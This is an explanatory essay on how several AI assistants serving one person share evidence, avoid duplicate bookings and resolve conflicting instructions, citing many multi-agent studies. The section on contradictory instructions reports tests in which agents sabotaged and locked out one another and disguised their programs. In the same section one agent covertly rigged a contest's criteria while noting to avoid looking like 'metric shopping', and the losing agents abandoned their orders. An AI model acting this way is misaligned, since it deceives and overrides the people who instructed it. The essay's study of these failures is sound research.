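| Round | Calendar assistant | Money assistant | What the announcements reveal |
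|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changeable | Non-refundable | The money assistant must have seen cancellations. The calendar assistant would have said the same with or without the email. |
| 2 | Changeable | Non-refundable | The calendar assistant now knows about the cancellations. Without the email it would have switched, so it must have seen one. |
| 3 | Changeable | Changeable | Nothing new. |

The assistants settle on the ticket that their combined evidence supports, and the calendar assistant never has to forward the email. But the money assistant can interpret the second announcement only if it knows that the calendar assistant had received its first one. Tsitsiklis and Athans call this a strong requirement, but point out that it is easy to meet if every announcement goes to everybody at once. They also assume that all the agents have the same model of the world, and leave open the case of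 different models, which Maya would face with three suppliers.

Assistants can also agree too soon, when the evidence is like the two coin flips described earlier. Suppose only the calendar assistant knows whether a client meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, and only the travel assistant knows which of those days Maya is flying. Both put the probability of a clash at 50 percent, so they agree immediately and learn nothing more, although they could find out whether there is a clash by telling each other which day they have.

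*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* tested a similar problem, in which one agent had the details of a customer's order and another had the product's specifications. Using the corrected rule to merge their probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. A model that read the specifications directly was right in all 60.

Tsitsiklis and Athans show that this can't happen in quadratic Gaussian problems. In these problems, the agents reach the decision that their combined evidence would support, as long as they remember their own observations, even if they forget old messages.

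### Mistaking another assistant's action for Maya's

Methods that learn preferences usually treat what a person does as evidence of what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers a person who is still learning what they like while a robot helps them choose. If the robot assumes the person already chooses well, it infers the wrong preferences. Observing the person for longer may not correct this. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behavior alone can't always separate a person's preferences from their biases.

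These sources are about a single assistant. With several, the inference can go wrong in a simpler way, because some of what looks like Maya's behavior is another assistant's. Suppose 90 percent of people who put price first would buy a non-refundable ticket, and 20 percent of people who put flexibility first would. If Maya bought one herself, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5, and the money assistant should raise its estimate that she puts price first from 50 to 82 percent. If the travel assistant bought it because of a default setting, the charge on her card would look the same but be no evidence of her priorities, so the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

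The mistake can reinforce itself. If the travel assistant relies on the money assistant's estimate and buys two more tickets of the same kind, the money assistant's estimate will rise to 99 percent, even though Maya hasn't chosen anything.

Her reaction to a booking is evidence of her priorities if she has noticed the booking. Suppose 5 percent of people who put price first would cancel such a ticket, and 30 percent of people who put flexibility first would. If she leaves the booking alone, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.70, which raises the probability that she puts price first from 50 percent to only 58 percent. The booking may also reveal something the travel assistant knew about her, but the money assistant must then check that it hasn't already counted that evidence.

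Assistance can also change what people want. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) studies how a robot's help can shift a person's goals, such as which tray they want to put an object on. If an assistant keeps booking aisle seats, Maya may come to like them. Choosing an aisle seat later would then reflect a real preference, but it wouldn't be evidence that the first bookings suited her.

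A record of who made each choice would prevent most of these errors. The card charge would need a note such as "booked by the travel assistant on its default setting, not yet seen by Maya".

### Facts that nobody mentions

The assistants can also leave out the one fact that matters. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this problem in human groups in 1985, using what are now called hidden profiles. In a hidden profile, the facts that everybody knows favor the wrong option, but the group could identify the right one by combining facts that only individual members know. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups discussed shared facts much more than unique ones, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts.

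Maya's ticket could easily become a hidden profile. All three assistants may know that she wants to see Lisbon, that June looks free and that the fare expires at midnight. Only the calendar assistant has read the email about leave, and if it doesn't mention that email, the three could readily agree on the wrong conclusion.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the method into a test with 65 tasks. In one, four agents choose among three places to shelter. They all know that two of the places have supplies or volunteers and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the third, North Hill. But only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to the first place, and only another knows that a dam is about to release water. The third agent knows that a supply truck was heading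 for the tunnel to the second place, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice.

Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. To find out why, Li and colleagues changed how the groups communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
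|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Every agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts per round and gives a reason to doubt the leading option | 80.0% | 72.7% |

The agents could reason well enough when given the facts, but they hadn't brought those facts up in discussion. Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than one point with seven, though each of those sizes was tested on only a handful of tasks.

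These were mostly models from 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported a similar test of newer ones. Groups of four copies of a model chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring somebody or buying a property, with 400 trials for each model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. The other models scored between 17 and 36 percent, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Most models therefore did worse after discussion than the 50 percent expected from random guessing, because the shared facts pointed toward the wrong option.

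Anthropic found that more capable models did better, and it has since released stronger ones. So the failure may be temporary, at least when the decisive facts are short and each agent can easily see them.

### What TeamGym found

Real assistants seldom have their facts laid out like that. TeamGym, the test by Park and colleagues described earlier, draws its problems from 12 collections of real material. Park and colleagues checked that each problem's facts were sufficient by having GPT-5.5 solve the problem at least once with all of them. To check that the facts were also necessary, they gave a sample of problems from two of the collections to a model that hadn't helped build them. The model agreed that the facts were necessary for about 96 percent of the sample.

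Eight models attempted the problems. Each team member was responsible for one fact, and a coordinator questioned the members one at a time and made the decision. The losses reported earlier, which averaged 22.9 points from spreading the facts over a team and a further 19.9 from hiding them in documents, varied a good deal with the material.

| Material | One model with all the facts | Team, facts given directly | Team, facts in documents |
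|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 90.4% | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| Tax calculations | 63.6% | 37.2% | 8.1% |
| Company filings | 59.2% | 25.4% | 17.1% |
| Medical records | 79.3% | 44.8% | 12.5% |
| Questions about software | 49.2% | 34.8% | 8.2% |

In the legal problems, about 5 of the 25 points lost by spreading the facts came from replies in a format that the software couldn't read, which had little to do with teamwork. The averages also include small and older models. GPT-5.5 lost nothing on the company filings in the table and only about 2 points on the tax calculations when its team received the facts directly. But it fell from 84 to 44 percent on questions about software, and from 97 to 66 percent on medical records. For a strong model, then, the loss from dividing the evidence depends heavily on the task. Booking a trip is probably closer to checking a filing than to understanding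 a large program, but nobody has tested that.

Some members made their teams perform worse. In one experiment with 44 tax problems, one member held nearly all the necessary facts and some held none. When Park and colleagues gave background documents only to the members with no facts, the success rate fell from 69.7 to 22.5 percent. They then deleted those members' messages, left the others unchanged, and had the model decide again. Success rose from 21.2 to 68.9 percent. Without the background documents, deleting the same members' messages made almost no difference.

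The theorem that free messages never hurt assumes that the receiver can ignore what it doesn't need, which these models couldn't do. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra messages misled the decider or just made the useful ones harder to find. Either way, if Maya's money assistant asks the others about June and the travel assistant has nothing relevant, it would be better for the travel assistant to say so than to offer something loosely related.

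Messages can also be too short. Raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased GPT-5.5's success rate on contracts and civil lawsuits from 55.3 to 78.6 percent. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain.

On the finance problems, two Qwen models did worse when a coordinator questioned the members than when the members took turns, and the difference was greatest when one member held most of the facts. That member nearly always got to speak, but a narrow question drew out only some of its facts. Telling it the general topics of its facts and asking it to report on each removed much of the extra loss, as did replacing the question with "It is your turn to contribute".

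Members can also help by passing on their conclusions along with the evidence. Adding the members' correct inferences to the facts they reported raised success by 15 to 18 points when a Qwen model made the decision, and by 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.5 did. But members also repeated each other's mistakes. GPT-5.5 decided best when all the members answered at the same time, without seeing each other's messages, whereas the Qwen models did better when members could build on what others had said. A strong model may decide better from independent reports than from a discussion.

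Park and colleagues also trained a small model for teams without a coordinator, in which each speaker chooses the next. Although they rewarded only the final decision, training raised the share of problems on which every member spoke from 62 to 87 percent. The score on company filings rose from 21.9 to 41.1 percent. On a different set of financial problems, where the teams tested were larger than those used in training, it rose from 33.5 to 41.1 percent.

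Replaying conversations with different deciders showed that the improvement came from the conversations. Those produced after training raised scores by about 7 points, while a trained decider made no clear difference. On the larger teams, however, the fuller conversations didn't clearly contain more of the necessary facts, so it is unclear why those teams improved. Each result comes from a single training run.

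### Shared memory and privacy

If all of Maya's assistants could read and write one memory, nobody would have to remember to mention the email about leave. A shared memory could also prevent double counting and mistaken attribution, but only if it stores enough detail about the evidence. An entry that reads "prefers cheap fares" doesn't show whether the evidence was one email or five, or whether Maya or an assistant chose the fares. A better entry would record what happened, who did it and which message it came from, and would mark any conclusion as a conclusion. Shao and colleagues list agent memory among the settings where models now merge several texts that often share a source.

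A large memory is also harder to use. In another experiment from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, one agent held a table of yes-or-no entries and another was told which entry mattered. With messages limited to 64 tokens, 74 of 100 answers were correct when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit, and all 100 were correct when the second agent first requested the entry it needed. Even when a compact code let the first agent send a complete table of 1,024 entries, the receiver got 3 of 25 cases wrong until it had more room to reason.

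A wrong entry in a shared memory would reach every assistant at once. Anthropic tested whether a model could detect an unreliable source by comparing four partly overlapping reports, one of which was sometimes false. As the false reports became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed about 85 percent accurate, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Such errors are detectable because the reports overlap, so a memory that merges matching reports into a single entry would remove the means of checking it.

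The main drawback for Maya is the loss of privacy. She let one company read her work email and another see her bank accounts, and a shared memory would undo that separation. She would lose privacy over everything in the memory, including what never affects a decision. In the earlier example, telling the money assistant about the email was worth $18 on average. If Maya would pay 10 cents to keep each of 500 work emails from the money assistant's supplier, she would value the privacy lost by copying the whole mailbox at $50. Deleting something would also be harder, since a conclusion drawn from an email can remain in the memory after the email is deleted.

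Assistants may be able to share less and still keep much of the benefit. In tests by Li and colleagues, a short exchange of facts did nearly as well as full disclosure with GPT-4.1, but noticeably worse with Gemini. Each agent had few private facts, and the tests involved no real person's secrets, so they are only indirect evidence about sharing information from a mailbox.

Alternatively, the assistants could keep their own memories and share a list of topics, like the labels that helped in TeamGym. The calendar assistant could list "changes to June plans", and the money assistant would know to ask before buying a ticket for June. Even then, the calendar assistant's supplier would learn from the question that Maya may be traveling, and a label such as "family health" would reveal much of what she wanted to keep private.

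## Preventing duplicated and conflicting actions

Even if Maya's assistants shared everything they knew, they would still need some difference between them to determine which one acts. Without it, assistants that reasoned alike would all conclude that she needs a flight to Denver, and each would book one.

### Why identical assistants collide

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give the example of two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of people, one that needs to go home and one that needs to go to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip. If both taxis have to follow the same rule, the best rule is for each to choose its trip by tossing a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because whichever trip it chooses,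 there is an even chance that the other chooses the same one.

Coin tosses work less well in larger teams. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if N agents choose independently among K tasks, using the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different tasks is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

When identical agents choose tasks independently and without communicating, the highest probability that they all choose different tasks is 50 percent for two agents and two tasks, and 22 percent for three agents and three tasks. They can, however, all choose the same task every time.

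Language models have this problem to an unusual degree. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 models to make open-ended choices, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. They rewarded some for giving the same answer as another participant of their own kind, and others for giving a different one.

| | Two people agree | Two copies of a model agree |
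|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Rewarded for differing | 3.5% | 27% |

The models often produced correct explanations of why they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing. Making their output more random helped them differ but made them worse at matching. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly, so buying assistants from three companies gives Maya some protection against duplication but also causes more mismatches.

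Newer models may do better. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of 13 models in one-round games without communication. In games that reward players for making different choices, several small models came close to the worst possible result. The only two frontier models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the standard game-theoretic benchmark in nearly every type of game.

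Collisions also happen when agents have more freedom. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a game together, Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents that had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million and accepted 117. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) traces this kind of overload to agents that reason the same way about the same history. Agents that independently randomize with the same probability are much safer, because their choices aren't correlated.

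Maya's assistants have different names, permissions and inboxes, but these differences help only if the assistants know how to use them. Yuan and colleagues tested this with two copies of a model that had to collect eight balls, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent reached for it. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference. With randomness turned off, the pair never finished, with or without the labels, because after each collision both agents changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

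### Fixed areas of responsibility

The simplest remedy is to give each assistant its own area. If only the travel assistant may buy flights, the calendar assistant can't buy a duplicate. Security companies already do something similar. In Alspach (2026), *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’*, one executive worries about six agents contacting the same security analyst after an employee reports a suspicious email. Another says his company gives each agent a very narrow job to avoid such overlaps.

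Fixed areas of responsibility tend to fail at their boundaries. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, split an eight-step invoice calculation among eight agents, one step each. All ten runs failed over whether to round the numbers at every step or only at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never agreed, and none of them was responsible for the decision. Maya might have the same problem with the hour between landing in Denver and her first meeting, because the travel assistant handles the flight and the calendar assistant handles the meeting, but no assistant is responsible for the time between them.

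Giving agents separate areas also doesn't stop one from relying on something that another is about to change. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which one agent was repairing a faulty setting in several online services while another made a test copy of one of them. The second agent copied the service before the first had repaired it, and the first missed the copy because it had already listed what needed fixing. Each agent changed only its own things and reported success, but the fault remained in the copy.

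### Conventions

A convention is a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to follow it. For example, Maya's assistants might have a convention that the one she spoke to first does the booking. Assistants that share a convention don't need to message each other before acting. People can sometimes coordinate without agreeing on a convention. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two people who must choose the same number from 1 to 100 without communicating. They may succeed by choosing a number that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. However, the same options may not stand out to models from different companies, so it would be safer for Maya to write the convention down.

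A convention must also account for how many assistants a task needs. "Take the first task on the list if your name comes first in the alphabet" sends two assistants to different tasks, but does harm when a task needs both. Yuan and colleagues therefore had each agent determine, before acting, whether the agents' roles already divided the work and whether each task needed one agent, all of them, or several in sequence. Each agent then planned a division of labor for the whole team and did its own part. The success rate was 99.6 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for agents that tried to predict each other's actions. Those predictions were over 90 percent accurate when the agents had to choose the same target, but only about 30 percent accurate when they had to choose different ones.

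Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that agents with different styles of reasoning can reach different conclusions about how to divide the work. The agents in their tests had more steps to resolve this, but Maya's assistants might have bought two tickets by then.

### Auctions for tasks

An auction gives a task to whichever agent seems best placed to do it. The classic version is the contract net, which Smith described in 1980 (cited in *Cost-Effective Communication*, 2025). As *COALESCE* (2025) describes it, a manager announces a task, the other agents bid, the manager picks a winner, and the winner does the work and reports back. This prevents duplication because each task has one winner, and it can take account of circumstances that a fixed division of tasks would miss.

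Bids are hard to judge because a language model's skill at booking travel is hard to express as a number, and its own estimate may be wrong. *Agora* (2026) takes a calibrated estimate p of the chance that an agent will succeed, raises it to a power γ between 0 and 1, and weighs the result against the agent's price and speed. With γ = 0.5, the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02, while the difference between 0.50 and 0.60 shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. The auction is therefore less sensitive to small differences between agents that are all likely to succeed. It needs one estimate for every pairing of a task with an eligible agent, so 20 tasks and three assistants would need up to 60 estimates.

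A supplier that earns a commission also has a reason to exaggerate. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) finds that existing protocols don't adequately distinguish abilities an agent merely claims from those someone has vouched for.

An auction wouldn't necessarily have prevented Maya's double booking. The conference organizers' email and her entry in the travel app were two separate requests for the same trip. If each had started its own auction, the two winners would each have booked a flight.

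### Announcing intent before acting

Assistants can also tell each other what they are about to do. In *MPAC*, the protocol for agents of independent principals, a formal announcement lists the objective, the resources the agent will use, a priority and an expiry time. A central service checks each announcement for overlap with other plans. It also puts messages in a single order, because otherwise two assistants could announce the same booking at the same moment, and then both go ahead or both withdraw.

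*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how well announcements work between coding agents. Two agents each had to add a feature to the same program, working on separate copies and exchanging messages. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. The agents' edits conflicted in 29.4 percent of cases when the first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5 percent when it did not. This is only a correlation, but it held at seven of eight levels of difficulty.

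Fewer conflicts didn't mean more successes. Pairs that could exchange messages did no better overall than pairs that couldn't. The agents often agreed on where each would edit but not on what the finished program should do. In one case, they divided up the lines of code successfully and never discussed which values to use. Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures and found three main causes:

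- In 42 percent, an agent had clearly explained its work and its partner carried on as if that work weren't happening.
- In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26 percent, the agents failed to communicate something, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

Successful pairs made commitments specific enough to check. Maya's assistants would do better to announce a flight number and booking reference than to say "I've handled Denver."

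Later systems have closed much of the gap. *Relic* (2026) reports that its pairs succeeded on 79.1 percent of the benchmark, compared with 59.1 percent for the best earlier pairs without a leader. On 47 tasks using Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent succeeded 26 times, an ordinary pair 13 times and a *Relic* pair 28 times. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to show that two agents are better than one, but the model succeeded about twice as often in the better-organized pair as in the ordinary one.

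Where agents post their plans also affects how much text they produce. Destefanis and Aste found that requiring teams of eight agents to coordinate through shared files cut their text by about 42 percent on a task that needed many messages, because several agents could read one file. On a task that already relied on files, the requirement increased the amount of text.

### Locks and leases

A lock gives one assistant exclusive use of something until that assistant has finished. If the travel assistant locks "flight to Denver", no other assistant can book one. A lock is stronger than an announcement because the system enforces it, so the other assistants don't have to remember it.

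Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a simple way to prevent duplicated work. Each of 16 agents claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the software made the second choose another. This worked while there were many separate faults to fix. It stopped working when the agents had to compile Linux, a single huge task, because they all fixed the same fault and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using a reliable existing compiler for a randomly chosen majority of the files, so that different agents found faults in different places.

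Locks worked poorly for the coding company Cursor. Its agents failed to release them, or changed the shared file without taking one. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting (Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Lin adds in a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that more prompting didn't help, and that the agents rarely used a tool for waiting until another agent had finished.

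Locks can cause long waits because a model may run for minutes while it holds one. *S-Bus* (2026) points out that a single lock shared by all agents makes them queue behind one another. Separate locks reduce the queue but can cause deadlock. If the calendar assistant has locked Maya's calendar and needs her card, while the travel assistant has locked her card and needs her calendar, neither can continue.

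A lease is a lock that expires, so an assistant that crashes or forgets to release it doesn't block the others indefinitely. Expiry also eventually ends a deadlock. But the expiry time is a guess about how long the task will take. If the airline's website is slow and the calendar assistant's ten-minute lease runs out during the purchase, the travel assistant can take a new lease and buy a second ticket.

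### Version checks at the moment of writing

Version checks let all the assistants work at once and check for conflicts at the end. They address two problems that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow from database research. In a stale read, an agent acts on something that has changed since it looked. In a lost update, two agents start from the same version of a file, and whichever saves last erases the other's work. Maya's itinerary could lose its hotel address this way if the calendar assistant added a meeting to an older copy that lacked the address.

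With a version check, each assistant states which version of the itinerary it started from. If the itinerary has changed since, the system rejects the new text and the assistant must start again from the latest version. Lin found this simpler and more robust than locks, although Cursor's agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

Rejecting an agent's work can waste minutes of thought. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) compared the two methods in 900 sessions with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When one agent edited a text and another reviewed it, both methods discarded the reviewer's change every time. The paper recommends locks when wasting a model call is worse than missing a chance to collaborate, because a lock can stop an agent before it does the work.

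Lyu and colleagues tried a third approach, a system that lets agents work at the same time and notifies an agent if something it has read changes. The agent then judges whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. The researchers compared the approaches on ten pairs of tasks.

| Approach | Speed compared with working in turn | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
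| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Version checks | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, and 83% more text to process |
| Notification and repair | 1.4 times | Agents misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

Lyu and colleagues designed the pairs to conflict, so the 13 percent doesn't indicate how often uncoordinated agents succeed in everyday work. The results suggest that when agents conflict often, locks and version checks eliminate nearly all the time saved by working in parallel.

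The bigger limitation for Maya is that version checks protect only things that have versions. Even if a check blocks outdated changes to her itinerary, an assistant could still buy her a second plane ticket.

### Request identifiers

Some actions are harmless to repeat. Setting an alarm for 7:00 twice has the same result as setting it once, but buying a ticket twice leaves the person with two tickets. Lyu and colleagues distinguish actions that set a value from actions that add something new. A request identifier makes the second kind safe to repeat. The assistant attaches the identifier to its order, and the seller records it. If another order arrives with the same identifier, the seller returns the original booking instead of making a new one.

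Identifiers usually protect against a single program repeating its own order, for instance after a lost connection. They can also keep two assistants from both booking Maya's flight, but only if both independently produce the same identifier. The identifier must therefore describe her need, such as "Maya, Denver conference, outbound flight", rather than the individual attempt.

A lease and an identifier might have handled the double booking. Suppose the calendar assistant began at 1:50 and the travel assistant at 2:01.

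| Time | With a lease | With a request identifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1:50 | The calendar assistant claims the flight for 30 minutes | The calendar assistant labels its order |
| 1:55 | It buys the flight and marks the claim as done | The booking service sells it a flight and stores the label |
| 2:01 | The travel assistant sees the claim and stops | The travel assistant starts comparing flights |
| 2:03 | | It sends an order with the same label, and the service returns the first booking |
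| 2:05 | The airline's confirmation reaches the travel assistant | The airline's confirmation reaches the travel assistant |

The lease saves the travel assistant two minutes of searching, but it prevents a second purchase only because the calendar assistant left a record. If the calendar assistant had deleted its claim after paying, the travel assistant would have found neither a claim nor a confirmation at 2:01 and would have bought another ticket. Carlini's agents could safely delete their claims because they first put their finished work where the others would see it.

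The identifier works without the travel assistant checking a list, but both orders have to pass through the same service. Maya's calendar assistant books through her employer's travel site and her travel assistant doesn't, so neither seller would see the other's identifiers. The assistants also have to use the same identifier, and it has to be specific to the trip. Maya would get two flights if one assistant wrote "Denver trip" and the other "Denver conference", and if both wrote only "Denver", the service might refuse to sell her a ticket for another visit.

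Some duplication isn't worth preventing. Lin reports that Cursor accepted some overlapping work because preventing all of it slowed everyone down, and agents soon fixed the problems it caused. Maya can also accept harmless repetition, but not three assistants each buying tickets.

### How Anthropic's swarms divided their work

Two of the experiments Anthropic reported in August 2026 show how larger groups of agents perform when they must organize themselves. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own computer, but all had the same instructions and reviewed each other's findings on a shared forum. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to specific parts of the code.

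With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the swarm processed 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents, and about half the flaws it found were in places where the independent agents hadn't been told to look. Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient on the core code that both groups searched, so the swarm's advantage came largely from its freedom to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find.

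The two lists shared only 12 flaws, and the independent agents found 9 that the swarm missed. The swarm's members also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. They began with identical instructions, so their differences presumably came from what they read and found along the way. The task was forgiving, however, because an agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil the others' work.

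Building a game was harder because each part had to fit the others. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game. It tracked how many of the agents' proposed changes became part of the shared program, and how much of the code in an agent's files other agents had written.

| Model | Proposed changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, and fewer still in larger swarms | Agents worked on the same files |
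| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the swarms of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively. Many of these conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict by hardly working together. In effect, their agents kept to fixed areas of responsibility that nobody had assigned. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of its changes. Assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference.

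All the games were bad because they were confusing and ran at unplayable speeds. A high merge rate shows that agents avoided conflicts, but it doesn't measure whether anybody wanted what they made. Maya's assistants could likewise finish every task without a conflict and still plan a trip she would hate.

### When the instructions contradict each other

The assistants described so far had compatible orders. To see what happens when orders conflict, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same computer, which ran a program's backend (the part users don't see), and told each copy to rewrite the backend in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic had seen similar behavior in real use. It ran the test 120 times for each model, with each run lasting up to four hours.

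In Anthropic's tests, every model soon mistook the other agents' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Agents shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own programs to protect them. Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups: those that ended by force, when one agent shut the others out; by passivity, when all but one gave up; or by truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop; and those that never settled.

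| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most runs ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most runs settled within two hours, though some Mythos Preview runs went through force before a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, in some cases after one agent had first won by force |

Newer models did better, but Anthropic found that more skilled models aren't necessarily more cooperative. The Mythos models were often very effective at locking the others out before they resolved the conflict.

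The agents' suspicion is easier to understand given what each could see. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident would make an agent's work disappear 10 percent of the time and a deliberate act would do so 90 percent of the time. Three disappearances would then multiply the odds of a deliberate act over an accident by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, so the agent is right to rule out an accident. But an opponent and a colleague with different orders would leave the same traces, so the disappearances can't help the agent choose between them. Its choice depends on how plausible each seemed beforehand, and nobody had told the agent that it had colleagues.

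When one agent locks the others out to defend its work, it gives them real evidence of hostility, so retaliation reinforces the original mistake. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated because they didn't consider the other agents' goals. When agents did recognize that their orders conflicted, they often apologized, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

Agents can settle a conflict among themselves and still fail the people who instructed them. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents working in different programming languages agreed to hold a contest, which the language with the fastest version would win. The Rust agent proposed criteria that looked neutral but would probably favor Rust, and its notes included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents conceded gracefully and gave up on what they had been told to do, although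 nobody had asked for the fastest version and the agents had no authority to make speed the deciding factor.

If Maya's travel and money assistants disagreed about a hotel, they might settle it by agreeing to take whichever room had the best reviews, and Maya might not find out that they had disagreed. Their agreement serves her only if it follows a rule she would accept or leaves the decision to her.

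### Rules for settling a conflict

Suppose Maya tells her calendar assistant on Monday to keep Thursday evening free for a visit to her father. On Wednesday she asks her travel assistant for the cheapest flight home from Chicago, and that flight leaves on Thursday evening. The assistants could use any of several rules to resolve this conflict.

**The latest instruction wins.** Under this rule, the travel assistant books the flight and Maya misses the visit. She probably didn't mean that, as she may not have thought of her father when she asked about flights. The rule works better when a new instruction concerns the same choice as an old one, as when she asks for an aisle seat and later for a window seat. The assistants also need to know when she gave each instruction. Yang and colleagues describe a "stale correction", in which an agent starts to carry out a plan before it receives the message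 that changes it.

**Explicit priorities** can settle conflicts between assistants. If Maya has said that family matters more than saving money, the visit stays and the travel assistant looks for another flight. *MPAC* lets agents attach a priority to each plan. Lyu and colleagues instead rank the agents before the work starts, which also prevents deadlock because notices pass only from agents earlier in the order to later ones. Ranking Maya's concerns would probably suit her better than ranking her assistants, since any assistant may handle both trivial and important matters. But a simple ranking ignores how much is at stake, so it would protect the visit even if the next flight cost $900 more and her father would be just as happy to see her on Friday.

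Assistants can take reversible actions first. For example, the travel assistant could reserve a seat that it can cancel for free, which leaves both options open. In the system that Lyu and colleagues built, a tool must prepare a way to undo an action before taking it. Payments and outgoing emails can't be undone, so the system holds them until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

In the Lisbon example, the cautious choice is the changeable ticket, which costs $80 more but is still better unless the probability that Maya puts price first is above 71 percent. When assistants disagree, they will seldom have good reason to be that confident, so the rule is a sensible default. It is less helpful when waiting is also irreversible, as with a fare that expires at midnight.

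**Agents can return the question to the person.** *MPAC* points out that this is always possible when the agents have a single principal. Maya could settle the matter in one sentence, though asking her takes some of her time and attention. Once a time limit has passed, *MPAC* agents that are still waiting can't change whatever is in dispute. This freeze would have stopped the fight over the backend, but it could also make Maya lose the last seat on the plane.

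Nobody seems to have compared how well these rules resolve conflicts between one person's assistants, so how to combine them is a matter of judgment. A reasonable order would be to pause anything irreversible, then apply any priority Maya has stated that clearly fits. A later instruction should replace an earlier one only if both answer the same question. Any conflict that remains would go back to her.

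Before using any of these rules, the assistants should check that both of them have an instruction from Maya. Her money assistant cancelled the Denver hotel because it guessed that the $310 charge was a mistake, while the travel assistant was acting on dates she had entered herself. A record of where each action came from would have shown this, and the room would have stayed booked.

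## Keeping assistants within what the person wants

An assistant can do something Maya doesn't want without conflicting with another assistant. When the money assistant bought the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon, no other assistant was trying to buy it or stop the purchase. Each assistant Maya adds could make a similar mistake, so the risk grows with the number of assistants, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning.

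### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The curse arises when several agents want the same good result, any of them can take some action alone, and each judges the action's value with some error. The action then happens whenever the most optimistic agent thinks it worthwhile. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. One landowner who expected little harm did so, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

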